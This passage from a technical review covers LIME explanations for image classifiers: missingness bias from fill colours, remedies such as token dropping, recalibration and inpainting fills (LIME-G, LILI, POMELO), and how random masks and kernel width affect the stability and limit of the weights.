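The pattern held across the photographs. When half of the squares were black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A 14-by-14 grid with half its squares black looks rather like a crossword, so these predictions are reasonable responses to the black squares rather than to what was photographed. The LIME package's random masks also hide about half of an image.

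ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly even when the least salient squares were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones. ViT-S kept its original predictions much longer, and when they changed, the new class was usually related to the original.

Jain and colleagues checked whether black squares on ResNet-50 were a special case:

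- **Other networks.** They found the same bias in ResNet-18, VGG-16, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, and InceptionV3, the architecture in Arteaga's tutorial.
- **Other colours.** The average colour of the data set, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel all gave results close to those for black.
- **Other shapes.** Very large squares reduced the bias. Superpixels did not remove it: ResNet-50 still suffered significantly when 50 of them were black, in images that had more than 130.

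LIME normally uses superpixels, so it matters for the Labrador how much worse squares are. Balasubramanian and Feizi report ResNet-50's accuracy with black fills, averaged over every share of the image hidden. The average was 0.181 when squares were removed at random and 0.340 when the most salient squares were removed first, although losing the most informative parts should lower accuracy more. Squares removed at random make the image look like a crossword, which a solid block does not. With quickshift superpixels the order was as expected, at 0.395 for random removal and 0.124 for most salient first, so the crossword effect seems to be mostly a problem with squares. But layer masking still raised the figure for random superpixels from 0.395 to 0.551, so black superpixels also lower accuracy themselves.

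### Eight colours and 28 comparisons

Jain and colleagues then ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. These are all the combinations of red, green and blue at either zero or full strength. For each explanation, they used 1,000 perturbed images and ridge regression.

Eight colours make 28 pairs. For each pair, they took the k highest-weighted squares from each of the two explanations of a photograph and calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of squares in both sets divided by the number in at least one. They averaged this over 10,000 photographs and repeated the calculation for a range of k.

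The explanations for ResNet-50 agreed only a little more than random ones would. Two random choices of 20 squares out of 196 have about two squares in common. The explanation made with a black fill is therefore little help in predicting which squares a white or yellow fill would highlight.

The surrogate was fitted to the logit, so competition between classes under softmax can't be the main explanation. The fills must have changed the logit in different ways, or the random masks must have made the weights noisy. Noise may well account for part of the disagreement, since 1,000 perturbed images are few for 196 squares. The husky comparison separates these two causes by keeping the masks fixed, but it covers only one photograph and two fills.

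The result also shouldn't be applied directly to the package's defaults, because most of the eight colours are garish, mean colour is not among them, and a grid of squares is unusually vulnerable to missingness bias. A LIME picture of a Labrador made with superpixels and mean colour is probably less sensitive to small changes of fill than the pictures in this experiment. The experiment does show that the fill colour can affect the explanation, so it shouldn't be assumed to be cosmetic without checking.

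### Can a test tell good explanations from random ones?

Jain and colleagues used the top-k ablation test to check whether the highlighted regions matter to the network, which is a separate question from whether explanations made with different fill colours agree. The test hides the k squares that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. If the explanation is good, hiding a few squares should be enough to change the prediction.

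They tried four explanations on each network: the network's own, one from the same architecture trained from a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random ranking. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation worked best, followed by the one from the other ViT-S, while ResNet-50's explanation and the random ranking had little effect.

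The test itself paints squares black, and black squares anywhere change ResNet-50's predictions. If hiding 20 random squares is enough to make the model predict "crossword puzzle", even a perfect ranking can't do much better than a random one. So the ResNet-50 result doesn't prove that its LIME explanations are no better than random. The missingness bias may have spoiled the explanations, the test or both, and we can't tell which from this experiment. The same thing happened with another explanation method, which searches for a mask directly instead of fitting a surrogate.

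### Blur, dropped tokens and retraining

Jain and colleagues examined three possible remedies. The simplest is to blur the hidden region instead of painting it. Blurred patches reduced ResNet-50's bias compared with solid colours but did not remove it. Blurring also leaves some information visible. When the researchers blurred entire photographs, they could still roughly tell what many of them showed. A blurred Labrador is still a pale dog-shaped object, so blurring lowers the risk that the patch suggests another class but raises the risk that it resembles what it covers.

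Dropping tokens requires no fill. A vision transformer labels each token with its position and can process any number of them, so the remaining tokens keep their positions when others are missing. This is closer to deleting a word from a sentence than anything a convolutional network allows. With black squares, ViT-S was less biased than ResNet-50, but dropping the tokens worked better still.

Explanations made by dropping tokens are perfectly consistent across fill colours because no colour enters the calculation. This consistency is not evidence that they are faithful, since a method that always highlighted the top left corner would be equally consistent. The ablation test on ViT-S is better evidence, because the network's own explanation did better than the alternatives, although that test also removes squares by dropping tokens.

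Dropping tokens has practical limits as well. Superpixels rarely line up with the squares that become tokens, so Jain and colleagues dropped every token that a hidden superpixel touched, which removes somewhat more of the picture than the hidden superpixels cover. The method also requires access to the inside of the network, whereas LIME's main attraction is that it works without such access.

The third remedy is to train the network on images with missing patches, so that such images are familiar to it. The researchers trained new copies of both networks on images with half of the squares missing, painted black for ResNet-50 and dropped for ViT-S. The retrained ResNet-50 changed its predictions much less readily, and its own LIME explanation now did clearly better than the others in the ablation test. Retraining made little difference to ViT-S.

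This is the clearest sign that unfamiliar patches caused much of the trouble. But the retrained network is a different network, so if its explanation highlights the dog's face, that doesn't establish that the original classifier relied on the face.

### Correcting the classifier's response

Some later methods change how a trained network handles missing regions without retraining it. Layer masking, which Balasubramanian and Feizi proposed for convolutional networks, works at every layer, filling a narrow border around each missing region with averages of the neighbouring values. The aim is to process only the visible part of the image, without creating an edge for the filters to detect.

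They compared LIME explanations of ResNet-50 on 512 photographs by greying out the 20 superpixels that each explanation ranked highest, then measuring the network's accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better explanation. With quickshift superpixels, accuracy was 0.570 for explanations made with black, 0.348 for grey and 0.229 for layer masking. Testing with grey may favour explanations made with grey, but it gives no such advantage to layer masking. However, layer masking, like dropping tokens, requires access to the network's layers.

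Two more recent methods adjust only the outputs. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) observe in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that networks give unreliable probabilities for partly hidden images. A probability of 0.8 is reliable, or calibrated, if the network is right in 80% of the cases where it gives that figure. Their method, ReCalX, divides all the logits by a number called a temperature before applying softmax. It groups images by how much of them is hidden and learns a separate temperature for each group, so an image with half its content missing can get a different correction from one that is nearly intact.

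On four image networks, ReCalX cut the largest calibration error under a zero fill by 85 to 97%. It also reduced the average change in LIME's explanations after a tiny change to the photograph, by 12 to 23% with a zero fill and by 9 to 13% with blur. These gains in stability are useful but modest, and a more stable explanation may still be wrong.

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes their order. If black patches make ResNet-50 favour "crossword puzzle", ReCalX can make the model less confident, but "crossword puzzle" remains the top prediction. Likewise, in the invented guitar example, "other" outranks "Labrador" in every copy with a hidden patch under the suggestive fill, and no choice of temperatures can bring the guitar's weight back to −0.41.

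*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) introduces a more flexible correction, MCal, which replaces the list of logits z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. MCal fits W and b so that the corrected output for a partly hidden image matches the network's prediction for the intact one. Like ReCalX, it can use separate corrections depending on how much of the image is hidden. This correction can change the order of the classes. In the guitar example, subtracting 4 from the logit for "other" whenever a patch is hidden would restore the clean-fill weights exactly.

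Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on medical data. In one example, a vision transformer correctly labels a brain scan "tumor", but labels it "healthy" after black patches cover irrelevant areas and leave the tumour visible. They measured missingness bias by how much the frequencies of the predicted classes shift when parts of the input are removed. MCal often reduced this shift more than retraining or changing the architecture did, though retraining did better on the brain scans. On those scans, MCal also improved LIME's explanations: the regions LIME ranked highest, when shown alone, preserved more of the network's confidence.

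These results are encouraging because MCal needs only logits and takes little compute to fit. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often superficial, more a distortion of the outputs than a flaw in what the network has learned. They did not test this on ImageNet, and a Labrador classifier with 1,000 classes would be a harder case. The full correction would have 1,001,000 parameters, and they warn of overfitting when there are many classes. They suggest, among other remedies, scaling and shifting each logit separately, which would take only 2,000 parameters. But MCal outperformed a standard calibration method of this form in the same experiments.

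## Filling hidden regions with generated content

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to make every perturbed image look like a real photograph. If LIME hides a Labrador's head, the region should be filled with something that could plausibly have been there, such as more lawn or the fence behind the dog. The classifier's output then can't be affected by a grey patch, because the image doesn't contain one.

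Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, gave this idea an exact form. Let v be the visible pixels, r the content of the hidden region and c the class:

p(c | v) = E[ p(c | v, r) ], with r drawn from p(r | v)

One classifies the image with every possible filling of the hidden region and averages the class probabilities, giving likelier fillings more weight. Nobody knows the true distribution p(r | v) for photographs, so a generative model must approximate it. Chang and colleagues accept that the quality of this model limits the quality of the explanation.

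### How an inpainting model completes a picture

An inpainting model takes an image and a map of the hole and returns a completed image. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Stable Inpainting*, write the result as

completed image = (1 − M) · x + M · G

where x is the image, M is 1 inside the hole and 0 elsewhere, and G is the network's output. The network computes G from the visible pixels, the map and, in many models, random noise. The visible pixels stay as they were.

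Developers usually train inpainting models by cutting holes in ordinary photographs and having the network restore the missing parts. For LIME, the fill should do nearly the opposite and leave the hidden object out. Wang and colleagues list this kind of training as one reason these models paint unwanted objects into holes.

Some models always fill the same hole with the same content. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) objects that this single fill is far from what the formula requires, which is an average over many different samples.

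### LIME-G

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, built inpainting into LIME and called the result LIME-G. They changed only how the hidden superpixels were filled, using an inpainting model called DeepFill-v1 instead of the grey in their version of LIME. They tested it on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes. For each collection, they used a separate ResNet-50 classifier and a separate DeepFill model, both trained on the same kind of pictures.

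They first tested how well different fills remove an object by covering the whole bird in 1,000 photographs and running Inception-v3 on the results. The network still recognised the bird in 26.4% of the blurred images, 13.3% of the grey ones, 8.9% of the inpainted ones and 4.4% of those filled with random noise. Inpainting therefore removed the bird more effectively than grey, but random noise, which needs no generator, worked better still. Covering the whole bird is also easier for a generator to handle than LIME's random masks, which usually leave pieces of the animal visible.

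Two of three accuracy measures favoured LIME-G on ImageNet:

- **Localization.** A box around the highlighted area counts as an error if it overlaps too little with a box that a person drew around the object. The error rate fell from 28.05% to 26.55%, a difference of 30 photographs in 2,000.
- **Deletion.** This test sets pixels to zero in order of importance and measures the area under the falling class probability, so lower is better. The score fell from 0.136 to 0.117, against 0.208 for random explanations.
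- **Saliency metric.** The two methods were about equal on this measure, which reappears below.

The deletion result is the most convincing of these because the test doesn't inpaint anything, so it gives LIME-G no built-in advantage. The improvement was even larger on Places365 (from 0.192 to 0.158).

Agarwal and Nguyen also made five explanations of each of 1,000 photographs, using 500 new perturbed images for each explanation. With 50 superpixels, the average rank correlation between explanations of the same photograph was 0.57 for LIME and 0.67 for LIME-G. With 150 superpixels, the averages were 0.16 for LIME and 0.38 for LIME-G.

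One of their examples, a white kuvasz dog, suggests why. Nearly all the grey copies scored close to zero whatever LIME had hidden, so the regression had almost no variation to fit. The inpainted copies kept a high probability unless the dog's eye was missing. Across 200 photographs, about a fifth of the grey copies had "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom) as their top class.

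Plain LIME was steadier than LIME-G on one group of photographs, mostly of birds and medium-sized objects. In the examples from this group, the inpainted copies kept a high probability whatever LIME hid, which again leaves little for a regression to explain. A photograph of a Labrador on a lawn could well belong to this group.

### Eight colours and a band-aid

In July 2026, Lindl and colleagues returned to the idea with a newer generator. They first checked whether a better choice of fill colour would be enough. They tried filling each hidden superpixel with black, its own mean colour, the mean colour of the whole image, or the mean colour of the neighbouring superpixels. They also tried four medians: those of the pixels along the image's border, the superpixels along the border, the neighbours' mean colours, and all the superpixels' mean colours.

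These are the eight rules that failed on the band-aid photograph. LIME-G failed on it too, but the new method, LILI (Leveraging Inpainting for Local Interpretability), ranked the band-aid first.

The evidence for ranking the band-aid first is that the network's output was sensitive to small changes in its pixels. This is suggestive, but such sensitivity is only one kind of explanation. Lindl and colleagues also chose this photograph because default LIME fails on it, so the example shows that colour rules can fail but gives no estimate of how often.

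LILI fills the hidden regions with LaMa, a fairly small inpainting network that can use information from the whole image and fills it in a single pass. Diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture over many steps, often produce better pictures, but they would be slower, and each explanation needs about 1,000 pictures.

### The rose hips that came back

One problem with LaMa is that it can fill hidden regions well enough to restore the object LIME hid. In one example, LIME hid three rose hips and LaMa painted them back in, so the completed picture closely resembled the original. The superpixels had not quite covered the fruit, because Quickshift tends to leave thin remnants at the borders of objects, and LaMa reconstructed the fruit from these remnants.

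Lindl and colleagues therefore widen the hole. Around each point on a superpixel's outline, they add every pixel in a square that reaches m pixels in each direction. The hole for a perturbed image is the union of its widened hidden superpixels. With m = 8, LaMa replaced the rose hips with background, and the class probability dropped sharply.

Widening the hidden regions also hides parts of neighbouring superpixels, which LIME may have recorded as shown. Arteaga's 299 by 299 pixel photograph had 68 superpixels. If they were equal squares, each would be about 36 pixels wide. With half of its neighbours hidden, a visible superpixel would lose about 16% of its area on average when m = 3 pixels, and about 40% when m = 8. Real superpixels have more irregular outlines and would lose more, so at m = 8 a superpixel recorded as shown may be little more than half visible.

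### What the measurements show

Lindl and colleagues compared the three methods on ImageNet photographs with InceptionV3:

| Measure | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image realism (FID, lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency metric, mean at best width (lower is better) | −1.625 | −1.744 (8 pixels) | −1.816 (3 pixels) |
| Interquartile range of the saliency metric | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.07 |
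| Stability (Kendall's W, higher is better) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | 8.7 to 9.2 | 12.1 to 12.6 |

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how far one set of images is from another. It runs both sets through an Inception network, records 2,048 features per image and compares their means (μ) and covariances (Σ):

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

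Here the two sets were 10,000 photographs and 50,000 perturbed images, five for each photograph. LaMa's pictures are much closer to photographs than mean-colour patches are. But the perturbed images are made from the photographs they are compared with, so a generator that restored every hidden region perfectly would score close to zero. Restoring the rose hips therefore improves the FID. The FID shows that the classifier is receiving realistic pictures, which was one of the aims, but not that anything has been removed.

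The saliency metric concerns the explanation itself. It keeps the superpixels above some threshold weight, crops the photograph to the smallest rectangle containing them, enlarges the crop and classifies it:

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

where a is the crop's share of the image and p is its class probability. A small crop that the network still classifies confidently gets a low score, with a minimum of about −3.0. The study takes the best score over 20 thresholds for each of 100 photographs.

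LILI's mean is 0.191 lower than LIME's, which is equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller with the same class probability. The scores for the middle half of the photographs span about 1.1, almost six times that difference. The gain could still be real, since both methods explained the same photographs and LILI might be slightly better on most of them. Checking this would require the spread of the differences for individual photographs, which the study doesn't give.

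LILI's score also depends on the width of the hole. Changing only m moves its mean between −1.816 and −1.692, and at 8 pixels it does worse than LIME-G. The headline figure somewhat favours LILI because it is the best of four widths, picked on the same 100 photographs that produced it, while plain LIME was tested in only one configuration. Even without widening, LILI scored −1.766, so LaMa alone accounts for most of the gain. The study didn't include a useful control, filling widened holes with the mean colour.

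Lindl and colleagues explained each of 100 photographs ten times, with the same superpixels but new random masks, and compared the rankings of the ten superpixels with the largest average weights. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The average rank correlation between two runs is (10W − 1)/9, which is 0.88 for LIME, 0.84 for LILI and 0.69 for LIME-G.

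LIME-G was less stable than LIME in this study but more stable in the 2019 one. The studies used different classifiers and numbers of perturbed images, among other differences, but the fill is a likely reason for the conflicting results. The 2019 study compared inpainting with grey, and the later study compared it with mean colour, which disturbs the network less than grey does. Inpainting may be more stable than grey but not more stable than mean colour.

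Lindl and colleagues suggest another cause of instability. Mean colour gives a hidden superpixel the same appearance every time, but LaMa's fill depends on which other superpixels are missing. This can help when an object spans two superpixels and disappears only when both are hidden. However, the surrogate treats "hidden" as a single condition, even though the fill differs from mask to mask.

LILI's extra time is modest on the GPU used, but plain LIME could process nearly three times as many perturbed images in the time LILI takes. Those additional images would also make LIME's weights more reliable.

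### Changing the whole picture at once

Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, go further and drop the holes. Their generators alter the entire image, so features that belong together can change together even if they lie far apart. They propose three criteria for a good set of perturbed images:

- **Distribution alignment.** The images should resemble the data that the classifier meets in use.
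- **Diversity.** They should vary in many directions and lead the classifier to different classes.
- **Locality.** They should stay close to the original.

These criteria conflict. Returning the original image unchanged would satisfy the first and third perfectly, but it would give a regression no information.

One of their generators is a normalizing flow, a network that converts an image into a list of numbers z and can convert it back exactly. POMELO mixes z with a random list z*:

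new z = (1 − λ) · z + λ · z*

One generator draws the mixing factors λ at random around 0.5 and converts the result back into an image. The other, a diffusion model, turns the photograph into noise by a reversible procedure, then adds a little randomness while reversing it to produce a variation on the original.

Since every superpixel changes to some degree, a mask of ones and zeros no longer works. POMELO gives each superpixel a number between 0 and 1 based on how much its pixels changed, where 1 means no change, and fits the linear surrogate to those numbers. This measure is rough, because a change of lighting can alter every pixel of a dog's ear while the ear is still clearly an ear.

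Ademi and colleagues tested the method on small celebrity portraits with a hair-colour classifier. They measured the distance between the features of the perturbed images and those of the training data. The distance was 413 for untouched portraits, 398 for the flow, 415 for the diffusion model, 418 for ordinary inpainting, 423 for mean colour, 611 for grey and 717 for black. Mean colour did surprisingly well, perhaps because small patches of a 64-by-64-pixel portrait are nearly uniform. Black patches biased the classifier towards "black hair".

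Explanations made with the flow overlapped best with hand-drawn outlines of the hair, though Ademi and colleagues acknowledge that such overlap doesn't measure how the classifier decides. Filling with the mean colour gave explanations about ten times as stable as those from most other fills. In deletion tests, each fill did best when the test used that same fill, so the researchers decline to draw firm conclusions from these tests.

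The flow model took about 5 seconds to produce 1,000 images and the diffusion model took about 35, compared with 2 seconds for ordinary LIME. Both generators also need the classifier's training data or similar data, which a user of a commercial service won't have. Images from the thousand ImageNet classes would be much harder to generate than aligned portraits.

### Credit for an ear the classifier ignores

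Even with a perfect generator, LIME's weights would reflect the effect of replacing part of the image with something else. Most users probably want to know the effect of that part being absent, which can give very different weights.

An invented classifier looks only at a dog's muzzle and outputs 1 if it is a Labrador's and 0 otherwise. The photograph has two superpixels, a muzzle and an ear. When only the ear is visible, the missing muzzle is a Labrador's in 90% of plausible completions, because the ear strongly suggests the breed. When both are hidden, the muzzle is a Labrador's in 20% of plausible completions. The table compares neutral removal, the average over plausible contents, and a generator that always fills in the most likely content. As before, the four masks have equal weight.

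| Labrador probability | Neutral removal | Average over contents | Likeliest content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle and ear visible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only muzzle visible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only ear visible | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Neither visible | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Weight of the muzzle** | **1.00** | **0.45** | **0.50** |
| **Weight of the ear** | **0.00** | **0.35** | **0.50** |

The formula of Chang and colleagues gives the ear a weight of 0.35, even though the classifier never uses the ear and the generator makes no error. The ear gets this weight because it helps the generator predict the muzzle. When hidden superpixels are filled with their most likely content, the ear and the muzzle look equally important.

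*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the same effect in a related family of methods, where filling in plausible values spreads credit among correlated features, even if the model doesn't directly use all of them. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that whether this is right depends on the purpose. A scientist using a model to discover which features matter in nature may want the credit spread, but an applicant who wants to know why a model made a particular prediction does not, and neither does someone checking whether a network relies on a dog's face.

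Ademi and colleagues acknowledge that POMELO explains the model and the data distribution together. If every blond celebrity had blue eyes, their method would highlight the eyes as well as the hair. As they point out, this would help in finding spurious correlations, but the eyes could be highlighted because the classifier uses them or only because the generator learned that blond hair and blue eyes occur together.

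### The generator as a new source of error

Real generators can also redraw the object they are meant to remove. Widening the hole hides remnants of the object at its edge, but Wang and colleagues name other clues that lead a model to redraw it, including shadows, the shape of the hole and similar objects nearby. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) reports that models tend to fill a hole with an object of the same shape. *SmartEraser* (2025) warns that the usual inpainting method risks regenerating what it should remove.

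When a generator fills in the superpixels that LIME hides, its strongest clue to what was there is probably the rest of the dog. Lee, Benes and Yeh (2025), in *Tuning-Free Amodal Segmentation via the Occlusion-Free Bias of Inpainting Models*, found that diffusion models tend to paint whole objects, so consistently that they can be used to recover the hidden outlines of partly covered things. Because LIME hides half of the superpixels at random, some of the Labrador is nearly always visible. If the generator redraws a hidden ear, it pushes the ear's weight towards zero, as a mean-colour fill does to a region whose colour it matches.

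In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to remove harbour seals from drone photographs. Their seal detector still found seals in 8 of the 44 edited photographs. Realistic fills evidently don't guarantee stable outputs either. When the researchers replaced seals with boats, the detector could find nothing with one fill but detect a seal, with a confidence of 0.45, with another that looked much the same.

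The choice of generator is hard to justify in general. LaMa's developers trained it on scenes and celebrity faces, not on ImageNet's dogs. It produced the most realistic images for Lindl and colleagues, but Aghakishiyeva and colleagues rejected it because its fills were often unrealistic or incomplete. The best width was 3 pixels for LaMa and 8 for DeepFill. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) notes that Stable Diffusion fails to capture some ImageNet classes, especially fine-grained ones. Labrador and golden retriever are separate ImageNet classes, so a generator that renders retrievers imprecisely could change the Labrador probability just by painting the wrong breed.

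Generators may not be responsible for the improvements that studies credit to them. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) examines integrated gradients, a different method that adds up a network's sensitivity along a path from a reference image to the photograph. Recent versions use generative models to choose both the reference and the path. When the researchers tested the parts separately, random noise as the reference and a straight path did as well as the generators or better. That result doesn't transfer directly to LIME, which needs no path, but simpler fills would need the same test before LILI's lower saliency score could be credited to LaMa's realism.

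Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) used a generator more carefully in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*. They removed objects from 307 scenes to study how people and AI models describe them. Two people checked whether the object was gone from each edited picture, and the researchers discarded the failures. They then remade all 1,306 edited pictures with a second, very different generator, and their main findings held. They also measured changes outside the filled region, because removing a television, for example, had removed its pink glow from the wall.

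A user could run the same random masks through two generators at two widths and compare the weights. They could also look through a few dozen of the completed pictures for Labradors that should have been removed, since nobody could check all 1,000 by hand for every LIME explanation.

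## Which random masks are drawn, and how many

LIME draws new random masks in every run, so its weights change from run to run even when the photograph, the fill and the superpixels stay the same. Drawing more masks reduces this variation. But the values the weights converge to still depend on the fill, the superpixels, how LIME draws the masks and how much influence it gives each one, so drawing more masks does not necessarily make the weights more faithful to the classifier.

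### Why two runs differ

Runs differ because superpixels interact, and each set of masks samples the interactions unevenly. If the classifier's output were a constant plus a fixed contribution from each visible superpixel, the regression would recover the same contributions from almost any set of masks, apart from a slight effect of the ridge penalty, as long as there were more masks than superpixels.

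Suppose LIME draws eight masks to explain the classifier that outputs 1 only when both of a dog's eyes are visible. If each of the four combinations of visible and hidden eyes comes up twice, each eye gets a weight of 0.50. In another run, both eyes are visible twice, only the left eye once, only the right eye three times, and neither eye twice. The classifier now outputs 1 for two of the three copies that show the left eye and two of the five that show the right eye. The regression gives the left eye a weight of 0.64 and the right eye 0.36, although the classifier treats them identically.

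### How much a weight varies

The standard error that the Labrador tutorial's numbers implied is a special case of a general approximation:

standard error ≈ 2σ / √(n − d − 1), where σ = s · √(1 − R²)

Here n is the number of masks, d is the number of superpixels, and s is the standard deviation of the recorded probabilities. R² is the share of the variation in those probabilities that a linear surrogate can reproduce. Only the remainder, σ, causes disagreement between runs. A fill that makes the classifier's output vary widely therefore produces noisy weights if the variation comes from interactions between superpixels, but not if it comes from separate contributions that add up.

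The table uses σ = 0.22, the rough value for the tutorial.

| Masks | 50 superpixels | 68 superpixels | 150 superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.044 | 0.049 | no unique solution |
| 500 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The number of superpixels hardly affects the standard error once there are several times as many masks as superpixels. It affects the weights more, because cutting an object into more pieces usually leaves each piece with a smaller weight. These smaller weights probably explain most of the drop in LIME's stability that Agarwal and Nguyen found between 50 and 150 superpixels, since the formula predicts only slightly more noise.

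The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many. With 68 superpixels and the same σ, a gap of 0.02 between two superpixels' weights needs about 3,900 masks to be twice its standard error, and a gap of 0.01 needs about 15,600. The tutorial's near-tie for fourth place would need about 3 billion, if the true gap is as small as the fitted one.

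Researchers usually measure this noise by rerunning LIME and changing only the masks. Telnoff and colleagues average the rank correlation over all pairs of runs, and Lindl and colleagues use Kendall's W. Neither measure can detect an error that every run shares.

### How local the masks are

LIME is supposed to describe the classifier near one photograph, but a coin-flip mask hides half of the 68 superpixels on average. The number left visible averages 34, with a standard deviation of 4.1. A mask that shows 34 has a cosine distance of 1 − √(34/68) ≈ 0.29 from the original and, at the default kernel width of 0.25, a weight of about 0.50 in the fit. Masks about two standard deviations from the average, showing 26 and 42 superpixels, have weights of 0.31 and 0.69. The kernel therefore favours more complete pictures only mildly, and the weighted average number of visible superpixels is about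 35 instead of 34.

A coin-flip mask hides a quarter of the superpixels or fewer only about once in 45,000 draws, so in most runs of 1,000 the only nearly intact image is the unaltered original, which the package always includes. The original has an influence of 1 and the other 999 images have a combined influence of about 500, so the photograph that LIME is explaining accounts for about 0.2% of the total.

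Narrowing the kernel doesn't help much, because it only reweights the masks that LIME has already drawn. At a width of 0.1, the random masks that dominate the fit still show only about 38 of the 68 superpixels. The fit also becomes noisier, because fewer masks have much influence on it. Studying the classifier near the photograph would require drawing masks that hide fewer superpixels.

The kernel width can determine whether a superpixel counts for or against a class. In slides from October 2022, Garreau and Mardaoui plotted the weight of one superpixel in an ImageNet photograph for kernel widths up to 1, with ten runs at each width. The weight changed sign as the width varied, but it stayed within about 0.015 of zero, so LIME would probably not have displayed this superpixel. Repeating the run at one width would not have revealed the change of sign.

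### The limit that the weights approach

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the weights do settle down. Their theorem assumes that the classifier's output has some upper bound M in absolute value (1, for a probability) and that the regression has no ridge penalty. For any tolerance ε and failure probability η, there is then a fixed list of weights β such that LIME's fitted weights lie within ε of β with probability at least 1 − η, provided that

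n ≥ max( 2¹⁵ · d⁴ · e^(2/ν²), 2²¹ · d⁷ · max(M, M²) · e^(4/ν²) / ε² ) · log(8d/η)

where ν is the kernel width. The distance between the two lists is the square root of the summed squared differences, so the guarantee covers all the weights together.

This guarantee is useless as a guide to how many masks to draw. With 68 superpixels, a kernel width of 0.25 and a failure probability of 5%, it requires about 10⁴⁸/ε² masks. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the guarantee is poor when there are many superpixels or the kernel is narrow. It has to hold for every possible classifier, and its proof uses loose inequalities, so ordinary runs stabilize with far fewer masks.

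The theorem matters more because the limit has an explicit formula:

βⱼ = (1/c) · { σ₁ · E[π f(x)] + σ₂ · E[π zⱼ f(x)] + σ₃ · Σ E[π zₖ f(x)] }

The sum runs over all the superpixels k other than j. Each E is an average over random masks, zⱼ is 1 when the mask shows superpixel j, and π is the weight the kernel gives the mask. The constants c, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ depend only on the number of superpixels and the kernel width. (These sigmas are not the residual spread used above.) When the kernel is very wide, the formula reduces to the average probability when superpixel j is visible minus the average when it is hidden.

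The formula depends on the classifier only through f(x), where x is a perturbed image, including its fill. It also depends on the segmentation, because the index j refers to a superpixel. With a different fill or segmentation, LIME converges just as reliably, but to a different β.

### What the limit looks like for simple classifiers

For a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a coefficient λ and adds up the results, the limit is very simple:

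βⱼ = Σ λᵤ · (pixel value − fill value), summed over the pixels u in superpixel j

The kernel width does not affect the weights here, but the fill does. If a superpixel already matches the fill, its weight is exactly zero, however large the classifier's coefficients are there. Garreau and Mardaoui show this with a handwritten digit and a black fill. One superpixel lay where the coefficients were large, but its pixels were all black, so LIME gave it a weight of zero in all five runs. Zero is correct because painting that region black changes nothing, and LIME would return it with any number of masks.

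Their other test case is a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a given shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. Take a greyscale image that contains the shape, and let the fill be black. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1 and all the others get 0, which is what one would want. If the shape crosses p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each of them gets

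1 / 2^(p−1)

so two superpixels get 0.5 each and five get about 0.06 each. The kernel width makes little difference here. With 68 superpixels and the default width, the weights for two superpixels are about 0.51 instead of 0.5. In experiments on a handwritten digit with eight superpixels, five runs of 1,000 masks each agreed well with the predicted weights.

The size of the overlap doesn't affect the weights. If one pixel of the shape falls in a neighboring superpixel, that superpixel gets as much weight as the one containing the rest. The classifier does need both, but a small change in the boundary can halve the weight of the main superpixel even though the classifier is the same.

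The fill can have an equally large effect. Suppose the shape crosses two superpixels, and the mean colour of one is above the threshold. A black fill gives each superpixel a weight of 0.5. With a mean-colour fill, hiding the bright superpixel leaves its part of the shape lit, so its weight falls to 0 and the other's rises to 1. Both pairs of weights are limits as the number of masks grows, so they contain no sampling noise.

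The limiting weight also depends on how LIME draws the masks. The 2016 paper's method first picks how many superpixels to show. If every number is equally likely and every mask counts equally, the limiting weight for a shape that crosses p superpixels is 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)). This matches the coin-flip result for one or two superpixels. For five it gives 0.14 instead of 0.06, because this method more often draws masks that show nearly everything, and so more often shows all five pieces together.

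Small limiting weights are also hard to distinguish from noise. For a shape that crosses five of 68 superpixels, 150 coin-flip masks give weights with a standard error of about 0.035. The highest-scoring of the 63 irrelevant superpixels would typically get a weight of about 0.08 by chance, which is more than the limiting weight of any of the five relevant ones. With 1,000 masks, the standard error falls to about 0.01, and the five relevant superpixels would usually rank first.

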